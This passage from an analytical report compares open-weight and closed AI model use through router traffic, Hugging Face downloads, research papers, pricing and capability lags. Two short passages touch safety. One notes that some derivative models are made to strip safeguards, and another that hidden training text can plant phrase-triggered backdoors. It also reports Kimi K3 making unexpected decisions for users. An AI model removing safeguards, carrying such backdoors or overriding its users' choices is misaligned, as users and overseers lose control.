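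Neither estimate isolates the effect of cutting one model's price. The launch of DeepSeek V4 is perhaps more informative. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026), DeepSeek's share of the gateway's tokens rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May, while its share of spending stayed near 1%. Vercel notes that cheap models were already on the gateway but had won little traffic, and concludes that V4 was the first at its price to be good enough for production. If so, customers hardly respond to price until a cheap model is adequate for the job, and then respond strongly. One launch on one router can't establish this as a rule, but such a pattern would help explain why estimates from 2025 and 2026 differ so much.

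### Free models, long agent runs and the choice of categories

Free offers can put a model at the top of a ranking. Two of OpenRouter's ten leading models in the week to 6 September were free, according to 一色. In late August, a free model named Ox Alpha took first place within days of its release, reaching 17.5 trillion tokens a week. OpenRouter's entire traffic was about 115 trillion tokens in the week to 6 September. Ox Alpha's developer had not identified itself, so outsiders could not tell whether to count its tokens as open-weight or closed-model traffic.

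Makers of closed models also give away access. xAI made a coding model free for a time in 2025, so Aubakirova and colleagues left the company out of one of their charts. Free use cannot explain all of OpenRouter's growth, since paid tokens alone rose 44-fold, but that figure combines open and closed models.

Agents, which work through a task in many steps and often call tools, have a larger effect. In the April data in Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026), requests that ended in a tool call made up 22.2% of requests and 58.9% of tokens. Vercel puts such requests at 2.6 times as heavy as the rest, but that figure compares them with the average of all requests. Compared with requests that used no tool, they were about five times as heavy:

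(58.9/22.2) ÷ (41.1/77.8) ≈ 5

A model that becomes popular for agents can therefore gain a large share of tokens from a modest number of customers. In May, DeepSeek accounted for 49% of the tokens that coding agents used on the gateway but 4% of their cost, while Anthropic accounted for 28% of the tokens and 70% of the cost. Tokens are also a poor measure of work, because a model that needs twice as many tokens as its rival to fix the same bug looks twice as popular.

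Counting requests avoids some of this distortion but introduces another, because a one-line translation counts the same as a step in a long programming job. Spending gives more weight to work that customers consider worth paying for. For safety, request and token counts are more useful than spending, because a harmful answer is just as harmful when it comes from a cheap model. None of the three measures separates dangerous requests from ordinary ones.

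Classifying traffic by laboratory causes errors in both directions. Counting every OpenAI model as closed misclassifies the open-weight GPT-OSS, and counting every Alibaba model as open misclassifies those that Alibaba keeps closed. Vercel's method omits Qwen and any other open-weight models from laboratories outside its four, and the company calls the result conservative. Tunguz classified OpenRouter's traffic model by model and found that open models had 69.1% of the tokens attributed to a named model. The mid-June count by laboratory found 60%, but the two counts cover different periods and different parts of the traffic, so the nine-point difference does not measure the error from classifying by laboratory.

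### How much of the market routers carry

OpenRouter's figures leave out direct sales and self-hosting. Yicai Global points out that they also leave out cloud platforms, consumer apps and web products. Together these are most of the ways people use AI.

There is no sound public estimate of routers' share of all tokens. The closest available comparison is from the end of 2025, when OpenRouter was handling more than 1 trillion tokens a day. OpenAI's service for developers alone had averaged about 8.6 trillion a day in October, according to a16z's *State of AI*. OpenRouter's volume was about a tenth of the two companies' combined total. Its share of the whole market must have been smaller, because Google, Anthropic and the cloud companies were also selling tokens.

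OpenRouter has since grown to about 30 trillion tokens a day. The rest of the market has grown too, so the old ratio can't be updated without an equally recent figure for direct sales. For a sense of scale, Meta's employees used 73.7 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. OpenRouter handled about 25 trillion tokens a week across all its customers in May 2026, or 107 trillion in 30 days.

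Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) estimates OpenRouter's revenue in July at an annual rate of $140 million. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* puts the company's fee at about 5–5.5% on top of the cost of the models. Dividing the revenue by the fee suggests that customers were spending some $2.5–2.8 billion a year through OpenRouter. That is less than 2% of the $176.8 billion that 岳 reports for enterprise AI spending worldwide, but that total may include much more than tokens. OpenRouter's share of spending would also understate its share of tokens, because cheap models dominate its traffic.

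Customer counts also point to a small share. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that, among businesses in Ramp's records that buy AI, the proportion paying a platform that serves many models rose only from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July.

There are good reasons to doubt Aubakirova and colleagues' description of OpenRouter's small sample as a representative lens on use. A router mainly appeals to people who want to compare models and switch between them. A company that has settled on one model for heavy production use may save OpenRouter's fee by buying directly, as 一色 points out. The incentive to buy directly is strongest for closed models, because only the developer and a few licensed cloud companies sell them. A customer who has settled on a DeepSeek model still gains from a router that finds the cheapest of 40 hosts. Routers should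 therefore attract a larger share of hosted open-weight use than of closed use.

OpenRouter's data also omits self-hosted models, which leads it to understate the open-weight share, because all self-hosted models are open-weight except those that closed developers run for themselves. Aubakirova and colleagues found that small models were losing share on OpenRouter, but warned that total use of small models may have grown, since they are the models people most often run on their own machines. Nobody has measured self-hosted tokens well enough to tell whether they offset the closed-model traffic that goes directly to developers, which OpenRouter also misses.

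Open-weight models' share of the whole market depends almost entirely on use that routers don't record. Suppose that routers carry a tenth of all tokens and that 70% of those go to open-weight models. If the other nine-tenths resembled the American enterprises in Menlo Ventures' latest survey, where the open share was 19%, open-weight models would have about 24% of all use (0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.19). If half of the other nine-tenths went to open-weight models, they would have 52%, with no change in the routers' records.

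## Counts of downloads, derived models and research use

Download counts may reflect self-hosted use, which does not appear in router data, because people who host a model themselves usually get its weights from Hugging Face. Closed models have no downloads, so even a perfect count could only compare open models with one another, showing for example whether Qwen had overtaken Llama but not whether open models had overtaken Claude or GPT.

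### What a download records

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) defines a download as any request to the Hugging Face server for a model's files. A person who fetches a model once and uses it for a year is counted once, while a program that fetches the model every time it starts is counted each time. Many software projects run automatic tests whenever someone changes the code, and a test that needs a model may download it each time. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OPT-125M, a small, outdated model that hardly anyone uses but that the automatic tests for vLLM keep downloading.

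Other errors make the counts too low. Some hosts answer millions of requests from a single copy. The counts also leave out downloads from other hubs, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and weights that people pass from one private machine to another.

Most downloads are of small models. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters (weights) account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of the hub's August 2026 report. Many of the small models sort or search text and cannot hold a conversation. But even among the language models that Lambert and Brand track, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads. The most capable open-weight models, which raise the most serious safety concerns, therefore hardly affect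 the download totals.

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to its internal logs and could remove some of the noise from the download counts. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models, which accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. For many comparisons they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automated systems keep downloading old models after people have moved to better ones. This rule also excludes some real use, such as downloads by a hospital that still runs a model from two years ago.

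Download totals depend heavily on who counts them. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion for all the models in their study over five years. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's downloads at 942 million from November 2023 to March 2026, including 154 million in February 2026. Six months at February's pace would be about 0.9 billion, so either Qwen was downloaded several times faster after that or Alibaba counted downloads that the others left out, such as those from other hubs or of models derived from Qwen.

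### China's lead among open models

The ATOM Report covers about 1,500 prominent open-weight language models released since ChatGPT. Lambert and Brand left out image generators and search tools, and assigned each model to the country where its developer has its headquarters. By their count, Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Qwen accounts for about four-fifths of the Chinese total.

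The size of China's lead in downloads is less certain than the lead itself. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from the later data, so the method changed at about the time China took the lead. Some of the growth since then may come from automated downloads that the earlier filter would have removed. Counts of derived models provide a separate check, because a spike in downloads would not raise them. Chinese models were the base for 10% of new derived models in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026.

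Longpre and colleagues found a much narrower gap between Chinese and American developers. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers' models received 17.1% of downloads and American developers' models 15.8%. Individuals with no known affiliation accounted for 33.8%, and online communities with no single country for another 23.8%. These individuals and communities hardly appear in the ATOM Report, which tracks models released by established developers. Many of them republish or adapt those developers' models, so part of the Chinese and American share is counted under other publishers.

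Raw totals also favour models that are old or small. Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) corrects for both by comparing a model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM = the model's downloads in its first *t* days ÷ the tenth-highest figure for its size class at the same age

The tenth-highest figure comes from a pool of 20 popular models in each of seven size classes. Lambert and Brand chose tenth place because a few hugely popular models would distort an average. A score above 1 means that a model's figure is higher than the tenth-highest.

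Two models from the Qwen3.5 family show the effect. Sixty days after release, the version with 4 billion parameters had 6.3 million downloads and the version with 122 billion had 3.2 million. The published scores imply the divisors used here:

Qwen3.5-4B: 6.3 million ÷ 1.54 million ≈ 4.1

Qwen3.5-122B: 3.2 million ÷ 0.48 million ≈ 6.7

The small model had twice as many downloads, but the large one did better for its size.

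The metric also shows exceptions to Chinese dominance. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored about 20 after 180 days, one of the highest results in the report, while DeepSeek V3.2 scored about 0.6 after 90 days. American developers had released few strong open-weight models, but some of them were very popular.

However, an early score can mislead. DeepSeek V3.2 had about 650,000 downloads after 90 days, but a list that Lambert and Brand drew up on 23 May 2026 ranks it fourth in its size class, with 16 million. Either people adopted it late or an automated system began downloading it repeatedly. The metric also compares new models with older ones that reached the same age when far fewer people were downloading models. Downloads of the tracked models grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, which should raise the scores of recent releases.

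Lambert and Brand argue that download counts are consistent with other evidence of use. This holds better for countries than for individual models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came out in December 2025, and by January it accounted for 27% of the tokens handled by OpenRouter's leading open models. It did not have a comparable number of downloads, presumably because most people use a model that large through a hosting service.

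### One release, thousands of versions

Hugging Face (2026) published its latest report on the state of open source on 30 November. Its hub holds more than 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million small applications, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the report. More than 170,000 of the models derive from Qwen.

People make derived models in several ways. They quantise a model, storing each weight less precisely so the file fits on a smaller machine. They convert it to a format that runs well on laptops, fine-tune it on their own data, or merge it with another model. They can also train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour when loaded with it. Whoever makes the new version uploads it under their own account, and anyone can then build another from it.

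Suppose Alibaba releases a model and a volunteer publishes a quantised copy. A clinic fine-tunes that copy to summarise medical notes, and a hobbyist merges the clinic's version with another model. If Alibaba then discovers a flaw and publishes corrected weights, the three later versions don't change. The volunteer, the clinic and the hobbyist would each have to notice the correction and redo their work on the new weights, and they may no longer be using the model by then. Hugging Face (2026) noted in its spring report that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average. Some people publish derived models specifically to remove the original's safeguards and have no wish to restore them.

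Nobody has a complete list of a model's descendants. Hugging Face has a tag for naming the parent model, but it relies on uploaders to fill the tag in correctly, so estimates for Qwen vary. Hugging Face reported more than 113,000 derived models in March 2026, or more than 200,000 counting every model tagged "Qwen". Constellation Research quotes its August report as giving 151,448, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 that month in a statement to Fortune. Hugging Face's own figures for August and November are consistent. Qwen gained 180–210 derived models a day in the first seven months of the year, and four more months at that rate would bring 151,448 to about 175,000.

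These figures count published files, many of which have few or no users. Lambert and Brand use a stricter count that leaves out derived models with five or fewer downloads and copies that differ only in format. Upload counts are also becoming a weaker sign of human interest. 凤凰网 reports that in September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories (the hub's term for a project's folder of files).

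Large companies build on other developers' weights too. According to 华尔街见闻, most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantised, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese models. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 model repositories in that time, many of them versions tuned for their own products. An American name on a model is therefore a poor guide to who trained it or who decided what it should refuse.

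People who repackage models have become important distributors. In the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that converts other developers' models to run on personal computers, had the largest share of downloads of new models. Longpre and colleagues put its share at 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account and 4.6% for Qwen's. Anyone who downloads a converted copy relies on the converter to preserve the original model's behaviour and to replace the file if the developer corrects the original.

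Downloads are far more concentrated than the number of versions suggests. 华尔街见闻 reports that by August 2026, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of the models accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. That 1.5% is about 44,000 of the hub's 2.96 million models. Hugging Face could in principle examine all of them and cover nearly everything people download from it. That would help against flaws that spread by accident, but much less against deliberate misuse, since one person with one obscure copy may be enough to cause harm.

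Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, and that each of these models was among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. Hugging Face's spring report gives the same percentage for just 200 models, which makes downloads look even more concentrated but seems to be a misreading.

### Less training data to inspect

Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models whose training data was available fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% by 2025. In 2025, for the first time, models that published only their weights had more downloads than models that met the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

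Much of this fall probably reflects a change in what people download. Before late 2022, about three-quarters of downloads went to models that classify text or help search it, such as Google's BERT. The average model had 217 million parameters, and public datasets were often enough to train one. Large models that generate text and images then became popular, and their developers usually keep training data private. The figures therefore don't show that developers who once published their data have stopped. They are also consistent with Mozilla's finding that none of sixteen notable releases came with a full data recipe, since such a list would leave out many small models that people download.

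Outsiders checking a model's safety with only its weights can run as many tests as they like and study its internal workings, which is more than most closed developers allow. But a test only reveals behaviour that the tester thought to look for. With the training data, they could search for research on dangerous pathogens, or for copies of the test questions, which would make a good score meaningless. They could also look for text planted to make the model misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Without the data, they would largely have to guess the phrase.

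If a model's training data is undisclosed, developers who fine-tune it can't fully document what their own versions were trained on. A clinic that fine-tunes Qwen can publish every medical note it used, with the patients' consent, and still be unable to say what Alibaba trained the model on.

### What scientists use

Researchers usually name the models they use, whether open or closed, so scientific papers allow a comparison between the two that download counts don't. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched the full text of about 21 million articles and found 157,446 papers that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026.

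A program searched each article for model names. One classifier then checked whether ambiguous names, such as "Gemini" or "Falcon", referred to AI models, and a second judged whether the researchers had used the model or only mentioned it. A third removed statements about using AI to write the paper. To train the first two classifiers, Dunivin had a DeepSeek model label 1,500 passages for each task, after checking its labels against 150 passages labelled by humans.

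The classifier that separated use from mention was right about 89% of the time. One passage classified as use was enough to count a model family as used in that paper, so long papers that discuss many models had more chances of a false match. This may somewhat inflate the number of families counted per paper.

Dunivin separated papers that used one family of models, such as GPT or Qwen, from papers that used several. A researcher who sorts 10,000 news articles with a single model has chosen it over the alternatives. A researcher who compares eight models will probably include some open-weight ones whatever they prefer. The results for January to June 2026 differ accordingly:

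| | Papers using one family | Papers using several families |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 16,125 | 29,000 |
| Used an open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |
| Used Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Used GPT | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Used Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |

Closed models still lead in papers that use only one model family, though GPT's share of those papers fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2%. The 87.2% figure shows that open-weight models have become a standard part of comparisons, but not that researchers prefer them. Of all the model families used in those comparisons, 59.3% were open-weight. Papers take months to write and publish, so these figures describe choices that researchers made earlier.

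凤凰网 cites a result from Hugging Face's November report that looks quite different from Dunivin's. At the latest editions of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the main machine learning conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones. Both results can be true, because Dunivin's sample covers every field, while researchers at these conferences often need the weights to study or modify the models themselves. The categories also differ. Hugging Face counts a paper comparing Qwen with Llama as open-only, while Dunivin places it among the papers that use several families.

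Much of the growth is linked to China. Among papers that used a single family, researchers at Chinese institutions account for 44% of the increase in open-weight use since 2023, although they wrote about a quarter of the 2026 papers. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, against 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. The estimates for other open-weight models are 15.0% and 18.5%, respectively. Llama and Mistral both lost ground between 2025 and 2026, when they should have gained if researchers were choosing open weights mainly so that others could inspect and repeat their work. Dunivin concludes that price, language, quality and ease of access explain the shift better than a commitment to open science.

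## Prices, capability gaps and whether open models displace closed ones

An open-weight model can take over work from a closed model or do work that would otherwise not be done. A company might move its customer-service tool from Claude to DeepSeek, or it might have DeepSeek summarise ten years of old emails, a job it would never have run at Claude's prices. Both raise the open share of tokens, but only the move from Claude means that Anthropic can no longer filter or monitor existing work.

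### Growth in both kinds of model

In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (October 2026), Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, estimates weekly traffic on OpenRouter. The paper separates out the closed models of the American laboratories Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Four laboratories' closed models (trillions) | Everything else (trillions) | Four laboratories' share |
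|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

Traffic to the four laboratories' closed models grew nearly fortyfold over eighteen months, but their share of total traffic fell by almost two-thirds. Nearly all of that fall came in the first half of 2026, when their traffic almost tripled while traffic to all other models grew about sixteenfold.

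The "Everything else" category combines open models, including those from Google and OpenAI, with other developers' closed models. The figures also cover only three separate weeks, the last of which began four days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3.

Customers as a group clearly did not abandon closed models, but growth in traffic can hide displacement. If the four laboratories had kept their January 2026 share of 62%, they would have handled about 36 trillion of the 58 trillion tokens in the July week, 23 trillion more than they did. Some of that difference is work the laboratories lost, and the rest is work customers would not have run at closed-model prices. Traffic totals can't separate the two.

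Some customers do switch. Taboga cites a press report that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Quartz (2026) reports that US companies on OpenRouter sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models in every week from 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46%. In the first half of 2025, Chinese models had 4.5% of token traffic. That is a large change in where US companies send requests, but these figures too include new work as well as work moved from other models.

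### What happens when a new model arrives

One way to separate the two is to check whether use of existing models drops when a new one is released. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tried this with three releases on OpenRouter. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended it to six, comparing each new model with the five most popular models at the time for about 20 days before and after its launch.

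When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival companies' models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, quickly became popular without any visible drop in use of other models, so it seems to have brought new work to the platform.

This method assumes that nothing else affected usage at the same time and that the launch didn't draw people to OpenRouter from elsewhere. If Google's existing customers had come to OpenRouter to try Gemini 2.0 Flash, work they were already doing elsewhere would have looked new. The six releases were also all closed models. If usage of cheap open models follows the same pattern, much of their early use is new, but 20 days is too short to see a company slowly rebuild its product around a different model.

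Demirer and colleagues found that open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. They attribute the decline to popular closed models from xAI, especially the fast and cheap Grok Code Fast 1. Customers who had adopted open models were evidently willing to use a closed one if it was cheap enough.

How easily customers can move work between models depends partly on whether they already have several connected. Fradkin found that two popular coding tools, Cline and Roo Code, each ran on a mix of models. But in Microsoft's cloud records up to June 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others gave one model over 90% of their work. Those records mainly cover OpenAI's models, so they are better evidence of firms' habits than of how firms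 choose between open and closed models.

### Why competition among hosts makes open models cheap

The few cloud companies licensed to sell a closed model charge nearly the same prices as its developer, while hosts of an open-weight model can undercut one another.

Suppose running a model costs 40 cents per million tokens and a host charges $1. A second host offers the same model for 80 cents, and routers start sending it the traffic. The first host cuts its price to 60 cents, and the two keep undercutting each other until the price nears 40 cents, below which they would lose money. The hosts don't have to recover the cost of training the model, because its developer has already paid it.

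Demirer and colleagues found much of this pattern on OpenRouter. The number of companies running models there rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mostly because of newcomers serving open models. Fourteen open models had at least ten hosts each, while 137 had only one. Weighted by use, about 10.5% of open-model prices changed in a given week, compared with 0.9% of closed-model prices.

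To compare prices at equal ability, they ran a regression of the logarithm of each model's input price on its benchmark score, whether its weights were open and other features. In one version that allows for the model's age and developer, open weights lowered the log price by 2.0:

1 − e^(−2.0) ≈ 0.87

Open models were about 87% cheaper than closed ones with the same score. An OpenRouter analyst quoted by Quartz in July 2026 said Chinese open models were 60% to 90% cheaper than the leading American models.

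Competing hosts charge different prices for identical weights, and Demirer and colleagues found the spread unexpectedly large. Faster hosts charge more, but speed explains only part of the difference.

They also estimated how customers respond when one host is cheaper than another. They compared hosts selling the same model on the same day, so differences in model quality could not distort the result. A 10% lower price was associated with about 11% more tokens, an elasticity of 1.11. This is far above the 0.05–0.07 that Aubakirova and colleagues found across different models. Some of the response comes from OpenRouter's automatic preference for cheap hosts.

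A host that pays for filters and staff to monitor accounts has higher costs than one that does neither. Given that sensitivity to price, it could lose much of its traffic on a router.

The estimate also helps show how much new work low prices create. Some of the sales a host gains by cutting its price come from other hosts, so total use must respond less to price than a single host's sales do. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox, in which falling prices increase use so much that total spending rises, probably doesn't occur in the short run. Taboga thinks the paradox is already visible, because Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026 while tokens became cheaper.

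Both could be right, since companies may need months to find uses for cheaper models. But Nvidia's revenue is weak evidence that low prices caused the growth, because models also became much better over that year. The Demirer study has four authors, two of whom work at Microsoft and one at Amazon. Both companies sell open and closed models, so neither has an obvious interest in a particular answer.

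### List prices and DeepSeek's increase

Taboga gives July 2026 list prices for leading models, in dollars per million tokens, and the cost of running each one through the Intelligence Index, a set of tests from the firm Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Weights | Input price | Output price | Cost of running the tests | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
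| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

Open-weight models are much cheaper than closed ones on average, but not in every comparison. Kimi K3's list prices are 30% of Fable 5's, but completing the tests with it cost 43% as much, because it generated about 130 million tokens, compared with 63 million for the median model. Running the same tests with Grok 4.5, a closed model, cost about a quarter as much as with Kimi K3.

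DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Increases Prices For AI Services By Multiple Times* (2026), the price of output from its V4-Pro model rose from $0.87 to $3.96 per million tokens at peak hours, and the price for V4-Flash rose from $0.28 to $1.32. Off-peak prices are half the new peak prices. DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably". Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* adds that the old prices began as a promotion that DeepSeek said in May it would make permanent.

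The size of the increase depends on when a company sends its requests. Global Times' *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization* gives the peak hours as 9 am to noon and 2 to 6 pm in Beijing, which is night on the US East Coast. An American company that sends requests during its office hours pays about 2.3 times the old price for V4-Pro's output, while a Chinese company doing the same pays about 4.6 times. The peak price of cached input, which is text the model has recently processed, rose twelvefold. This raises costs most for agents, because they resend the same text at every step.

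Customers who object to DeepSeek's higher prices can buy access to the same model from another host, if other hosts have spare chips. DeepSeek's models still received the most requests on OpenRouter in October, so the price increase did not drive customers away from the models. Some customers may have moved to other hosts, though, where DeepSeek's own filters don't apply.

Closed developers were cutting prices at about the same time. Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that Anthropic canceled a planned increase for Sonnet 5. It attributes these decisions to Chinese competition. Engadget lists Luna's output at $1.20, less than V4-Flash's at peak hours. Such price cuts give customers a reason to stay, and may partly explain why use of closed models kept growing as their share fell.

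### A lag of about four months

Price matters only if the cheaper model can do the job. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Two methods give an estimate of about four months.

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, its Capabilities Index. Mozilla, citing Epoch, puts the average gap between the best open and closed models at 8 points, or about four months. On 1 September 2026 the gap was 5 points.

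Mozilla made its own estimate from the work of METR, an organisation that measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. By Mozilla's calculation, open models are 4.4 months behind. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag implies a ratio:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

The best closed model can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. Mozilla estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 can handle tasks of about 12 hours, so at that ratio the corresponding open model would handle tasks of about 7 hours.

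Mozilla concludes that either kind of model can do tasks shorter than eight hours and neither can do tasks longer than twelve. This oversimplifies, because a model fails half the time at its measured limit and succeeds at some longer tasks. Mozilla also reports that task length doubles faster for open models than for closed ones, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months rather than stay 4.4 months behind. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction. The four-month lag is best read as an average, since the gap widens and narrows as each side releases new models.

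For a closed developer, the lag is the average time before people can run a model comparable to its newest one without the developer's filters. The lag may be longer or shorter for a particular ability, such as finding software flaws.

Most work doesn't need the newest model. In December 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that even at the 90th percentile of OpenRouter's tokens, the model used scored about 0.6 on their scale of model ability, while the best available model scored above 0.7. The models used averaged 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. An open model four months behind is good enough for much of this work, so factors other than ability must be keeping many customers with closed models.

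### Kimi K3 against the best closed models

The 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models. It scored 57 on the Intelligence Index at its July launch, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By 1 September, closed models held the top four places on the index and open models held the next four. The best open model was three points behind the leader.

Mozilla compares Kimi K3 with closed models on several other benchmarks and labels the results "mostly vendor-run". Its sources are Moonshot, LMArena and Artificial Analysis, and the last column of this table gives the inferred source of each result.

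| Benchmark | What it tests | Result | Probable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontend Code Arena | Website code, judged by developers who don't know which model wrote it | Kimi K3 first at its debut | LMArena |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Multi-step work in a command-line terminal | Kimi K3 88.3, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8 | Moonshot |
| FrontierSWE | Real software-engineering tasks | Kimi K3 81.2, Fable 5 86.6 | Moonshot |
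| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional knowledge work | Fable 5 ahead by 92 Elo points | Artificial Analysis |

Elo points come from chess ratings and predict how often one side will win a comparison. On the usual scale, a lead of 92 points means that judges would prefer Fable 5's work to Kimi K3's about 63% of the time:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 0.63

Closed models have a bigger lead in work with very long documents. In a test that hides several facts in a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%. Kimi K3 also has less than half of Fable 5's output speed. Moonshot acknowledges that Kimi K3 is less polished in conversation and can be too proactive when a prompt is ambiguous, making unexpected decisions for the user.

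Open models may lag closed ones by so little partly because some developers train their models on a closed rival's answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of doing this through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and some 16 million exchanges, about 3.4 million of which it attributed to Moonshot. Nobody has ruled on the accusation, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train Kimi K3.

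Taboga doubts that distillation can fully copy a model's skill at long tasks. If the copy has a small chance ε of departing from the original's behaviour at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is:

1 − (1 − ε)^T

With ε at 1% per step, the chance of at least one error is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. The original model learned to recover from its own mistakes, but the copy was trained only on the original's answers and may not be able to recover from its errors. A distilled model might therefore come close to the original on short tests but be weaker in long agent runs. If Kimi K3's near-tie on Terminal-Bench holds up in independent tests, Moonshot probably did much more than copy.

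### Why customers stay with closed models

Price and measured performance did not explain which models customers chose in 2025. The economists Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter traffic from May to September of that year and found that closed models handled about 80% of tokens, although open models reached about 90% of their performance. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, and open models cost $0.23. Taboga describes the closed models' price as about six times that of open models, but these figures imply about eight times.

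According to MIT Sloan, Nagle and Yue estimated that the best use of open models could save the AI industry about $25 billion a year in a market of more than $35 billion. That figure leaves out switching costs. Nagle accepts that these are a valid concern, and they vary greatly between users. A company that moves from Claude to Kimi may have to rewrite its prompts, reconnect its tools and repeat its tests, and it may lose a supplier that accepts legal liability. Customers could therefore have had good reasons to spend much of the $25 billion.

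The steep fall in the four laboratories' share during 2026 suggests that the effort of switching models slows customers down but does not stop them. It should deter companies with established products more than new companies, which have no old prompts to rewrite. If so, closed developers would keep much of their existing work even as open models won a large part of the new work. This fits the traffic totals, though nobody has tested it directly.

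### What investors made of open releases

Financial markets offer evidence of what investors expect. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines US bond yields around 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. It measures the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, relative to the general trend. An earlier study by Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around releases, but nearly all the models it covered were closed.

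Björkegren also found that yields on 30-year government bonds fell around releases of closed models, by 0.13–0.18 percentage points, but found that they rose by 0.11–0.15 points around releases of open ones. When all releases were pooled, the effect was close to zero. Neither the models' performance nor their distance from the best available model explained the difference between open and closed releases, and neither did whether the open models were Chinese.

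One possible reason is that open models let many more companies invest in AI, which would increase borrowing and push yields up. Björkegren stresses that the release dates might coincide with unrelated news. The difference between open and closed releases held up in most of his checks, but the rise around open releases alone was often hard to distinguish from the trend. Even if both effects are real, they concern expectations for the whole economy, not whether open models take customers from closed ones. On that question, Björkegren cites the Demirer study, which found that open and closed models gain and lose share as their relative prices and abilities change.

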